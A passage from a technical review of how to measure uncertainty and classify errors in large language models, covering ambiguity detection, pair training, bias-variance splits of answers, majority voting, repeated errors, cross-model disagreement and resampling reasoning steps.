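Grouping answers by meaning treats any two answers as either the same or different. Walha and colleagues use degrees of similarity instead. They put the similarity of every pair of answers into a matrix, scale its eigenvalues to add up to one, and compute their entropy. The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and the logarithm of the number of answers if they have nothing in common. The method takes a lot of computation, since ten clarifications with ten answers each require a hundred runs per question.

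Neither version identifies which words caused the ambiguity. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) introduces ShaQ, a method that measures how much each phrase in a question contributes to the spread in answers between the question's clarified versions. One model picks out the ambiguous phrases and writes possible clarifications of each, and another answers the question under every combination of clarifications. ShaQ then assigns each phrase its *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory. Here, it is the average drop in entropy from clarifying that phrase, taken over every order in which the phrases could be clarified.

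Suppose clarifying phrase 1 alone lowers the entropy by 0.2, clarifying phrase 2 alone lowers it by 0.1, and clarifying both lowers it by 0.5. Phrase 1 contributes 0.2 if it is clarified first and 0.4 if it is clarified second, so its value is the average, 0.3. Phrase 2 contributes 0.1 or 0.3, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to the full reduction of 0.5. If each phrase were credited only with its contribution when clarified last, the sum would be 0.7, which is more than the full reduction.

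ShaQ chooses the clarifications of different phrases independently, but in the example that Lee and colleagues use to motivate it, the clarifications depend on each other. In "The man in the suit walked into the bank", deciding that the man is a bank robber nearly rules out reading "bank" as a riverbank.

The table gives AUROCs for how well these methods tell ambiguous inputs from unambiguous ones. AmbigInst contains artificial ambiguous instructions, and the task in AmbiEnt is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The newer method is Walha and colleagues' in the first four rows and ShaQ in the last two.

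| Inputs | Model | Semantic entropy | Hou and colleagues' method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Phi-4 14B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| AmbigQA | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AmbigInst | Phi-4 14B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| AmbigInst | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| AmbigQA | GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| AmbiEnt | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

Clarification helps, but every method here scores below 0.7 on AmbigQA, whose questions come from real users. ShaQ's advantage on AmbigQA also depends on the model. When GPT-5.4 mini produced and grouped the answers, Hou and colleagues' method scored slightly higher, at 0.65 to ShaQ's 0.64.

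Lee and colleagues also tested whether knowing which phrase is ambiguous helps a user fix the question, with a language model playing the user. ShaQ's feedback lowered the average entropy from about 0.375 to 0.337, with 5.5 words changed per question. A single semantic entropy score, which doesn't identify the phrase, lowered it to 0.342 with 6.5 words changed, so identifying the phrase helped only a little.

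All these methods depend on good clarifications. Tang and colleagues require each clarification to have exactly one right answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. They group clarifications that have the same answer and count each group as one. If every valid answer has at least one such clarification, the groups match the valid answers one to one.

Their method, CircleClar, uses this match. It asks the model several times to list all plausible answers. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, then answers that question several times without being shown the original answer. CircleClar keeps the original answer if it is the most frequent response and its frequency passes a threshold. In seven of twelve model-dataset combinations, CircleClar recovered the valid answers available to the model better than every method it was compared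 with.

An answer that passes this cycle can still be wrong. Suppose a model lists 3 as an answer to the pens problem and "clarifies" the question by saying that the school gave away 69 pens instead of 59. The answer to the new question is 3, so the model will return to it every time, but the new question contradicts the original. The cycle needs a separate check that each clarification is faithful to the original question.

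The method can also misclassify the uncertainty in open questions. If the clarifying model finds nothing to clarify in "Name one princess in Frozen", all 0.63 of the uncertainty falls within a single version of the question, and the method attributes it to missing knowledge. For such questions, it works better to ask for every princess, the rewording that made consistency informative in Yang and colleagues' study.

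### Showing the model a second answer

Another group of tests puts a candidate answer in the prompt and measures whether the model shifts towards it. A model that is missing a fact should copy the answer it is given, while a model that has learned that several answers are valid should not. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, first showed that this can work in an artificial setting. They trained a small model on coded questions, some with a fixed answer and some with an answer redrawn at random each time. When given a sample answer, the model copied it on the fixed-answer questions, even when it was wrong, but was unaffected by it on the random-answer questions.

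For ordinary text, they took each of the model's most likely next tokens, showed the model the passage completed with that token, and then repeated the passage without it. If any completion made the model much more certain of the next token, they took this as a sign of missing knowledge. Because the true distribution wasn't known, they used a larger model as a stand-in for it when judging the results. They counted the smaller model's uncertainty as missing knowledge where the larger model was nearly certain of the next token, and as roughly aleatoric where both models were uncertain.

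With LLaMA models, the test reached AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the smaller model's entropy alone. It failed on another family, Pythia, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54. It also depended on a special token marking the two passages as separate documents. Without that token, the AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.56. Probes on the smaller model's activations did much better, with AUROCs above 0.9 for some pairs of models, but Ahdritz and colleagues had first removed the borderline cases. When they put those back, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75 per cent in one experiment.

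These results are now mostly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, and the tests concern single tokens and count ignorance as aleatoric whenever the larger model shares it. The probes that Tomov and colleagues later trained on ambiguous questions performed worse, as the previous section described.

Yadkori and colleagues extended the idea to whole answers in 2024. They ask the model a question, put its answer in the prompt and ask again. They then measure the KL divergence between the distribution of answer pairs and the distribution that would result if the two answers were independent. For a model that splits 67 to 33 between two answers, the divergence is zero if the first answer has no effect on the second and 0.63 if the model always repeats its first answer.

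Yadkori and colleagues' score has done poorly in later tests. Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured how much accuracy improves when one discards the answers that a score marks as most doubtful. Their measure, the *prediction rejection ratio*, is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect ranking. With the model Qwen3 14B, Yadkori and colleagues' score had a ratio of 0.01 on AmbigQA, while five other scores had ratios between 0.39 and 0.54. Its ratio was only 0.20 even on TriviaQA, where Tomov and colleagues had found it useful. One likely weakness is that a model may copy an answer just because it appears in the prompt, or repeat a firmly learned mistake whatever the prompt suggests.

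### Training on pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict two independent answers to each question, for instance from two experts, and let it see the first answer while it predicts the second. A model that has learned the true distribution of answers gains nothing from seeing the first, just as a student who knows the material gains nothing from looking at a neighbour's paper. If seeing the first answer improves the model's prediction of the second, that means it hasn't fully learned that distribution.

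Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 67 per cent and answer B 33 per cent. If both are valid and experts give them in those proportions, two independent experts will give different answers 2 × 0.67 × 0.33, or 44 per cent, of the time. If only one is right and the model can't tell which, the experts will always agree, and a well-trained model should predict this.

| Experts' answers | Both valid, 67 to 33 | One right, but the model can't tell which |
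|---|---|---|
| Both A | 45% | 67% |
| Both B | 11% | 33% |
| Different | 44% | 0% |

The model's prediction for a single answer is the same in both columns. Comparing two ordinary samples doesn't distinguish the columns either, because separate runs differ 44 per cent of the time in both. The difference shows in how the model predicts the second answer when it treats the first as an expert's.

Johnson and colleagues turn this into a measure of how far the true probability of an answer *y* may lie from the model's estimate:

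variance = *p*(*y*) × [*p*(*y* again | *y* first) − *p*(*y*)]

When both answers are valid, seeing A first leaves A's probability at 0.67, so the variance is zero. When only one is right, seeing A first raises A's probability to 1, so the variance is 0.67 × 0.33, or about 0.22. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, these variances are correct on average over the questions that the model can't tell apart. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for answer distributions, because the second expert's answer is new information.

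The method needs that second answer during training, and most datasets have only one per question. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which extends the method to numerical predictions, proves that training with a single draw per question recovers only the total uncertainty. For example, if one copies each answer to make a pair, the two copies never differ, so the model learns to treat all variation as missing knowledge, even when a question has several right answers, as in the princess example.

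Johnson and colleagues tested their method on images that people label differently, an artificial language task and a navigation task, where it detected false statements and unsafe actions that had never appeared in training. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) later refined the theory. It points out that a model may give two predictions the same average probability but different variances, and can be right on average over both without being right for each. It proposes a stricter form of calibration that checks them separately. This later work concerns simpler prediction tasks than answering questions in words, so it leaves open how well pair training would work for a large language model.

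### Three versions of the same question

To compare uncertainty scores fairly, Goloburda and colleagues built 539 sets of three questions on the same subject. They started from MAQA questions with several answers and had GPT-5 rewrite each one in three ways. One version has a single right answer, another asks for any one of several right answers, and the third is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something essential. For example, an Indo-Aryan language "primarily spoken in the Jammu region" becomes one spoken in "that region". Human annotators checked every question. The underspecified versions had the most problems; of 592 drafts, the annotators rewrote 218 and rejected 26.

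Goloburda and colleagues tested 20 scores on three models. For an underspecified question, they counted a response as correct only if the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. The table gives the best score in each condition and its prediction rejection ratio.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | Semantic density, 0.74 | CoCoA, 0.62 | CoCoA, 0.58 |
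| Several right answers | Sequence entropy, 0.64 | CoCoA, 0.50 | Token entropy, 0.57 |
| One right answer or underspecified | Semantic density, 0.66 | Number of meanings, 0.53 | Stated confidence, 0.56 |
| All three kinds | Answer similarity, 0.55 | Number of meanings, 0.56 | Number of meanings, 0.50 |

Semantic density and CoCoA, which combine the model's token probabilities with the agreement between its answers, did best on questions with one right answer. On questions with several right answers, scores based on token probabilities alone did best on two models and came within 0.01 of the best on the third. Agreement is less useful there because valid answers also disagree with each other. Asking the model to state its confidence worked well for underspecified questions on Qwen. When all three kinds of question were mixed, counting the different meanings among the answers did best on two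 models. The best choice of score therefore depends on the kind of question, which users often don't know.

The models almost never asked what an underspecified question meant. Llama did so, or declined to answer, on 19 of the 539 questions, Qwen on 4 and Gemma on none. The prompt probably contributed to this, since it told the models to "Provide only the answer" in one sentence. Still, Tang and colleagues cite a similar finding by Su and Cardie that models often recognize that a question is ambiguous when asked directly, but answer it anyway in ordinary use. It therefore makes sense to ask about ambiguity in a separate prompt before asking for an answer.

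Nearly every response to an underspecified question counted as wrong, so the last two rows mostly measure how well a score identifies those questions. Phrases such as "that region" may also make these questions easier to spot than natural cases like the Jungle Book question, whose wording doesn't look incomplete.

### Using an estimate of ambiguity to predict errors

Staliūnaitė and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether an imperfect estimate of ambiguity is still useful. Their classifier separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on TriviaQA, where another language model had supplied the labels. The question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two possible answers, 256 in total or the 21 before the difficulty stops rising. The classifier gave it a 53 per cent chance of being ambiguous, and gave a question about the number of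 lines in a sonnet an only slightly lower chance of 44 per cent.

They used these estimates in two ways. First, they trained separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions and blended the outputs according to the estimate. Second, they adjusted a single predictor's output by an amount that depended on the estimate. On AmbigQA with Qwen3 14B, blending raised the prediction rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51. When the predictor used all six uncertainty scores, blending raised the ratio only from 0.56 to 0.57.

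It is less clear that the gains come from information about ambiguity. On TriviaQA, blending by the classifier's estimates raised semantic entropy's ratio from 0.64 to 0.76, but blending by the ambiguity labels raised it only to 0.67. For Yadkori and colleagues' score, the estimates raised the ratio from 0.20 to 0.57, and the labels didn't raise it at all. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, the classifier may be detecting other signs that a question is difficult, which would help predict errors without separating them from valid variation.

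An estimate this rough can help adjust a confidence score, but it is a poor basis for deciding which answers to mark wrong. Someone collecting errors to train a verifier would do better to start with problems like the one about pens, where the wording allows only one answer and a program can check it.

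## Sorting errors by whether they repeat

Marking each run right or wrong is easy when a question has one right answer that someone knows or a program can check. It then matters whether the wrong runs agree with each other. If a model answers the pens problem with 5 in most runs and 3 in the rest, taking the most common answer removes the error. If it answers 3 every time, a user who doesn't know the answer needs another source of information to notice the mistake.

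### Collecting the runs

A few runs give only a rough idea of how often a model produces an answer. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, work out how much more runs help. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives a certain answer, and let *t* be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who estimates *p* from *n* runs gets a share whose average squared distance from *t* is

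*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*p* − *t*)²

More runs shrink only the first term. Suppose the model answers 3 with probability 0.33. The typical error in the estimated share, which is the square root of the first term, is then 15 percentage points with 10 runs, 9 with 30 and 5 with 100. The second term stays at 0.11.

Thirty runs are usually enough to distinguish an answer that a model always gives from one that it often gives. If a model gives an answer 90 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing that answer in every run is about 35 per cent with 10 runs, but only about 4 per cent with 30. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) also used 30 runs, but to estimate the average score on a whole benchmark, and this brought the typical 95 per cent confidence interval below two percentage points.

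Zhou and colleagues also developed a method that needs fewer runs. It adds up the probabilities the model gave to the distinct traces leading to each answer, instead of counting runs, and drops answers with very little probability. On four sets of math problems, it matched the accuracy of ordinary counting with half as many runs. It requires the model's token probabilities, which users of commercial models can't always get.

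The model should be tested at the temperature people will use, since a lower setting hides occasional slips and a higher one adds more. If the provider fixes the temperature, the default is the only choice. Useful details to record for each run are the model version, the date, the full prompt, the sampling settings, the length of the reasoning, the trace if available, and the final answer. Outputs with no readable answer should have their own category, because counting them as wrong would confuse a formatting problem with a reasoning error.

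### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

At temperature zero the software uses greedy decoding. This guarantees the same output every time only if the computer calculates exactly the same scores, and servers often don't.

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If a machine that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1000, it rounds the result back to 1000, and adding another 0.4 does the same. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1000 gives 1001. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and how they split them can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied, but a long trace has thousands of tokens, and one changed token can alter everything after it.

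Potatmitis and colleagues tested temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 with three reasoning strategies on three benchmarks. Scores varied between runs about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more. The results don't show how much of this variation comes from the hardware. They named request batching, other features of the provider's infrastructure and the strategies' own random choices as possible causes, but tested none of them. Some of the strategies call the model many times and search among partial solutions, so they have more chances to diverge than a single call. Whatever the cause, one answer at temperature zero is only one sample, and it takes several to show whether the answer repeats.

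The full study covered 10 strategies, 12 models and 6 tasks, with 30 runs of each configuration. Potamitis and colleagues divided the variance in scores among its sources. About three quarters came from the benchmark, the system, the question, their interactions and the number of tokens used. Differences between repeated runs accounted for only 1.2 per cent when they compared strategies and 0.6 per cent when they compared models, while 24.8 and 26.7 per cent, respectively, remained unexplained.

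The small figures count only shifts in the score of a whole run. Suppose a model gets question A right and question B wrong on one run, and does the reverse on the next. Both runs have the same score, so the changes on the two questions count as unexplained variance rather than as part of the repeat effect. The share of variance due to reruns could therefore be anywhere from about 1 per cent to roughly a quarter. Sorting errors depends on the variation within single questions, which Potatmitis and colleagues leave to future work.

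### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard way to divide error into a part that repeats and a part that varies. Write each answer as a list of numbers with a 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for every other, which is called a *one-hot* vector. Let *y* be the vector for the right answer, *f* the vector for one run, and *m* the average of *f* over all runs. The error of a run is the squared distance between *y* and *f*, which is 0 if the run is right and 2 if it is wrong. Adding and subtracting *m* gives

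‖*y* − *f*‖² = ‖*y* − *m*‖² + ‖*m* − *f*‖² + 2(*y* − *m*)·(*m* − *f*)

Now average over the runs. The last term disappears, because *m* − *f* averages to zero, and what remains is

average error = ‖*y* − *m*‖² + average of ‖*m* − *f*‖²

The first part is the *squared bias*, the distance from the right answer to the model's average answer. The second is the *variance*, the average distance from the individual runs to that average.

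Suppose a model answers two questions 30 times each. It gives the same wrong answer to question A every time. On question B, it gives the right answer 10 times and two different wrong answers 10 times each.

| Question | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Both | 2.67 | 0.67 | 3.33 |

For question B, the average answer gives each option one third. Its squared distance from the right answer is (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or 0.67. Each run's squared distance from the average is also 0.67, which is the variance. Over both questions, variance makes up 0.67 of the total error of 3.33, or 20 per cent.

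The variance alone doesn't distinguish a mostly right model from a mostly wrong one. If the model answers the pens problem with 5, the right answer, in 67 per cent of runs and with 3 in 33 per cent, the variance is 0.44 and the squared bias is 0.22. If the percentages are reversed, the variance is still 0.44 but the squared bias is 0.90. Calculating the bias requires knowing the right answer.

The split also assumes that each question has one right answer and that the answer key is correct. If the key is wrong and the model is always right, the squared bias comes out as 2. If the key lists only Elsa for the princess question, a model that sometimes answers Anna appears to have both bias and variance, though it has made no mistake.

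High variance can come from guessing or from making a different mistake on each run, so it doesn't show that the reasoning was sound and the sampling unlucky. Different mistakes can also lead to the same wrong answer, which gives zero variance. One run might compute 7 × 12 as 74 and reach 3, while another gets 84 but then subtracts 59 and writes 15 instead of 25, which also leads to 3. The split describes only final answers, so finding the faulty step takes other methods.

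### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this kind of split to study how errors change as models reason for longer. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about how a model would behave in safety-relevant situations. They collected at least 30 samples per question.

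For multiple-choice questions, their main measure uses KL divergence instead of squared distance. They asked the commercial models for a probability for each option rather than a single choice. KL divergence needs a small correction when a probability is zero, since the logarithm of zero is infinite. They repeated the analysis with squared distance, which doesn't need this correction, and found the same pattern.

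The share of error due to variance rose with the length of the reasoning on every kind of task. Harder questions take longer to reason about, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. They split each question's runs at the median length. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer runs, although accuracy was about the same in both groups. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered this share for every model except Sonnet 4.

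Some of this variance comes from changes in the prompt rather than from sampling. For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples consisted of three runs with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. A model whose answer depended only on which examples it saw would show variance even if it always gave the same answer to a fixed prompt. To separate the two effects, one can first calculate the variance within each prompt.

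The study drew criticism soon after it appeared, partly because it called the variance share "incoherence" and drew conclusions about how advanced AI systems will fail. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM pointed out that the measure is a ratio, so a model that rarely errs can have a variance share near 100 per cent, while a broken model that gives the same output to every question has a share of zero. RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments the share stayed level or fell as models grew.

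Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, agreed about the broken model and revised the accompanying blog post to say that the measure covers only the make-up of the errors, not their number. He defended the result on size, noting that the share rose with size in two of three settings. One of those two was a survey in which people ranked machines, animals and institutions, and the other trained small networks to imitate an optimization procedure, so neither tested a language model answering questions. When language models answered questions, the share fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend was noisy.

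In *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a second critic accepted the correlation with length but doubted that it reveals anything about the models. The critic argued that a short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the options, while a long chain can justify more. Longer runs would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model. The comparison within questions doesn't rule this out. Whatever the cause, mistakes after long reasoning are less likely to repeat, so extra runs are more likely to expose them.

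### When majority voting helps and when it hurts

The simplest use of repeated runs is to take the most common answer, a method called *majority voting* or self-consistency. It works well when the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If the right answer is 5, and the model answers 5 with a probability of 67 per cent and 3 otherwise, a vote is right 75 per cent of the time with 3 runs and 88 per cent of the time with 11.

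If the model gives the wrong answer, 3, with a probability of 67 per cent, voting makes it less accurate. A single run is right 33 per cent of the time, a vote among 3 runs 25 per cent, and a vote among 11 runs 12 per cent. Voting removes variance and leaves the model's most common answer, whether right or wrong. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini. When they averaged the answers in groups, the variance fell in proportion to group size and the bias didn't change.

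A set of questions usually contains both kinds, so voting can raise accuracy at first and then lower it as more runs are added. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of being right on 60 per cent of the questions and a 40 per cent chance on the rest, and each question has only one possible wrong answer. A single run is right on 64 per cent of the questions. A vote among 5 runs raises this to 69 per cent, because accuracy on the easier questions improves quickly. With 31 runs it drops back to 65 per cent, and with more it approaches 60 per cent as the vote gets nearly all the harder questions wrong. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, found in real data that voting lowered accuracy on the hardest groups of questions.

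A high vote share is therefore useful evidence that an answer is correct, but not proof. In the GPT-4.1 data that Zhang and colleagues analysed, high-agreement answers were 42 to 83 per cent accurate, depending on the model and the benchmark.

### Repeated errors in larger models

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common repeated errors are. They took the model's greedy answer to each question and 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a repeated error when all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. This definition includes some errors that don't always repeat. A wrong answer that the model gives 90 per cent of the time would appear in all 15 samples about one time in five.

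Tan and colleagues tested nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but repeated errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Some of the varying errors may have turned into repeated ones, since larger models vary less overall. The researchers suggest that common misconceptions in the training data, or biases from later training, could explain the repeated errors, but they didn't test either explanation.

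This finding is consistent with the results on longer reasoning. Tan and colleagues used short factual questions and found that the part of the error that repeats makes up a growing share as models get larger. Hägele and colleagues found the same on easy questions, where the variance share falls as models grow. The variance share rises with long reasoning, which short factual questions seldom need.

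Tan and colleagues then tested how well standard methods detect each kind of error. They trained each probe, which reads a model's internal activations, on one of two sets of questions and tested it on the other. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across four models and both sets of questions.

| Method | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
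| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model itself | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probes on the model and a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy was among the best methods for detecting varying errors and the worst for detecting repeated ones. Repeated errors have almost no entropy, while some right answers vary a little, so right answers often score as more doubtful than repeated errors. The probes did better because they use information that the answers don't contain.

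### Why wrong answers agree with each other

Many samples may agree on a wrong answer because the model favours that answer on that question, so independent samples repeatedly produce it. They may also agree more than any fixed preference would predict, because something else links them. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much of the agreement each reason explains.

They worked with batches of 32 or 50 answers to a single question and kept only the batches whose most common answer was wrong. For those they calculated the average share of votes that the winner received, then compared it with the share expected under three reference models:

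- **Even spread.** Each answer is right with the model's usual probability for that question, and the wrong answers are equally likely.
- **Fixed preference.** The wrong answers have the shares that they had in the other batches for the same question. The batch under test is left out, so it can't help to predict itself.
- **Shifting preference.** The shares also vary at random from batch to batch, by an amount estimated from a separate set of questions.

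The main result is *coverage*, the agreement that the fixed-preference model predicts divided by the agreement observed. If the winning wrong answer gets 80 per cent of the votes on average and the fixed-preference model predicts 60 per cent, coverage is 0.75 and a quarter of the agreement remains unexplained. A coverage of 1 means that a fixed preference is enough to explain the observed agreement.

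Zhang and colleagues used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and problems from AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers. They analysed published data from three sizes of GPT-4.1 and collected new data from five open-weight models, two from the Gemma 4 family and three from the Qwen family.

| Models | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, mini and nano | 0.81–0.93 | 0.59–0.78 |
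| Five open-weight models | 1.00–1.01 | 1.01–1.06 |

For the open-weight models, a fixed preference explains essentially all of the agreement. Some values are slightly above 1 because only three other batches were available to estimate each preference, and simulations with the same number of batches produced the same excess. The even-spread model did much worse, explaining only 34 to 55 per cent of the agreement for GPT-4.1, so the wrong answers were far from evenly spread.

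Zhang and colleagues warn that their data can't show that GPT-4.1 has an extra source of shared error that the open-weight models lack, because the two groups differ in how the answers were collected as well as in the models. The open-weight answers all came from one fixed procedure at a temperature of 0.7. The GPT-4.1 answers came from 53 people on a graduate course who each wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the temperature.

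The different prompts could explain the gap by themselves. Suppose one prompt leads the model to answer 3 in 80 per cent of samples, and another leads it to answer 7 just as often. Samples within each batch agree strongly, but the average over several batches is divided between 3 and 7, so the fixed-preference model predicts much weaker agreement. This fits the finding that coverage on both benchmarks was lowest for GPT-4.1 mini with a plain prompt, which had about seven batches per question, compared with two or three for the other GPT-4.1 configurations. The shifting-preference model also predicted more than enough agreement to explain the AIME results.

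In the same data, an answer can repeat within a batch and change in the next. When Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of batches from GPT-4.1 mini, the most common answer differed on 40 per cent of the GPQA questions and 82 per cent of the AIME problems. Even when at least 98 per cent of the answers in a GPQA batch agreed, the most common answer changed 17 per cent of the time. An easy check on a repeated answer is therefore to ask the question again with a different prompt, though an answer that stays the same may still be wrong.

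### Testing an answer that repeats

Most sampling-based uncertainty scores, such as semantic entropy, vote shares and average similarity, only measure how a model's outputs cluster, so a repeated answer still needs to be checked against something outside the model. If no calculation or reliable document can verify the answer, a second model can help.

Suppose 80 per cent of a model's repeated answers are right. A second model gives the same answer 90 per cent of the time when the first is right, and makes the same mistake 30 per cent of the time when the first is wrong. If the two agree, the chance that the first model's answer is right rises from 80 to 92 per cent. If they disagree, it falls to 36 per cent. Disagreement is more informative here, and it identifies the answers that most need checking.

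*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, from April 2026, calculates a disagreement score by measuring how similar a model's answers are to each other and subtracting how similar they are to other models' answers. If a model always answers 3 and the others always answer 5, the first similarity is 1 and the second is 0, so the disagreement is 1. Adding the model's own variation to the disagreement gives a total uncertainty score.

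The study tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. It compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one model, so that both methods used the same number of answers. On every task, the total score predicted errors better on average. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, by 0.14 on questions within a conversation and by 0.13 on translation from German. On a set of difficult factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

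The gains were smaller on grade-school math problems. Of the answers left after the study discarded the most doubtful fifth, 54.2 per cent were right using the total score and 54.8 per cent using the model's own variation alone. The method works best when right answers look alike and wrong ones differ. Two sound solutions to a math problem may be worded very differently, so a score that compares whole responses can count a difference in method as a disagreement. Comparing only the final numbers would avoid that problem, at least for questions like the one about pens.

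A second model can also help without answering the question. Tan and colleagues gave the second model the question and the first model's answer, then trained a probe on the second model's internal activations to predict whether the answer was wrong. The last row of their table shows the result of combining this probe with one on the first model.

The choice of second model made a difference. For repeated errors by Qwen 2.5 7B on science questions, a probe on that model alone had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding a probe on Llama 3.2 3B raised it to 0.85, and adding one on Llama 3.1 70B instead raised it to 0.88. A probe on the 70B model alone reached 0.87, which makes the method practical for commercial models whose activations are hidden, because only the second model has to be open. Training the probe requires answers already marked right or wrong, and the probe becomes less accurate when new questions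 differ from the training questions.

### Errors that models share

Comparing models can't reveal a mistake that all of them make. Findings on how often models share mistakes appear to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made only 9.6 per cent of the errors that Qwen 2.5 14B repeated. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. If two models each picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree only a third of the time.

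The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6 per cent figure also includes questions that the Llama model got right. If the Llama model got 16 per cent of the questions in this second set wrong and chose the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, the overlap would be 9.6 per cent. The low overlap may therefore be due in large part to the Llama model's greater size and accuracy, and two equally capable models could share many more of their errors.

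Comparing two models' answers is less informative when the models share errors, whether they agree or disagree. In the example above, suppose the second model makes the same mistake 60 per cent of the time instead of 30. Agreement then raises the chance of a right answer only to 86 per cent, and disagreement lowers it only to 50 per cent. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, which would worsen this problem.

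Using a second model from a different developer probably helps, but models from different developers are often trained on much of the same text. Anyone relying on agreement between models should measure how often the models make the same errors on questions with known answers, using the same kind of question and the same prompts as in actual use. When every model agrees, the only way to find out how many of the answers are wrong is to check a random sample by hand or by program.

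## Finding the step that caused the wrong answer

To find out whether a reasoning step led to a wrong answer, one has to change the step, let the model finish the problem many times, and compare the answers with those it gives when the step is unchanged. Checking the trace for false statements isn't enough, because a false step may have no effect on the answer and a sound step may make a later mistake more likely.

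### Wrong steps and influential steps

A step is influential if changing it would change how often the model reaches the right answer. A step can be wrong or influential without being both, as these examples from the pens problem show. The percentages are invented.

| Step | Sound? | Right answers if the step stays | Right answers if the model writes another step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7 × 12 = 74" | No | 4% | 96% |
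| "7 × 12 = 74, but I should check that" | No | 95% | 96% |
| "Divide first: 84 ÷ 5 − 59 ÷ 5" | Yes | 70% | 96% |
| "The school starts with 7 boxes" | Yes | 96% | 96% |

The second step is false, like the first, but the model redoes the multiplication and gets 84 in nearly every rollout, so the mistake does almost no harm. The third step is correct, since 16.8 − 11.8 is 5, but it leads the model to work with decimals, where it makes more mistakes. The last step is correct and changes nothing.

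Only the uncorrected "7 × 12 = 74" is a causal reasoning error. Judging steps by success rates alone would also flag the division, and rollout-based labels used to train a verifier can contain the same mistake. Searching only for false statements would flag the multiplication that the model later corrects. Finding the cause therefore requires both checking whether the step is sound, using a calculator, a proof checker or a careful reader, and measuring its influence with rollouts.

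### Resampling from a step

One can measure a step's influence by generating two sets of rollouts that share all the text before it. The first set keeps the original step, while in the second the model writes a different step in its place and continues from there.

Suppose 20 of 100 rollouts reach the right answer with the step and 60 of 100 do without it. The estimated effect is 0.40. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

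√(0.2 × 0.8/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.063

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 0.28 to 0.52. With only 10 rollouts in each set, 2 right in one and 6 in the other, the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.79, so the step might do almost nothing or ruin most runs. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many rollouts. Estimating this effect to within 0.05 either way would take about 615 in each set.

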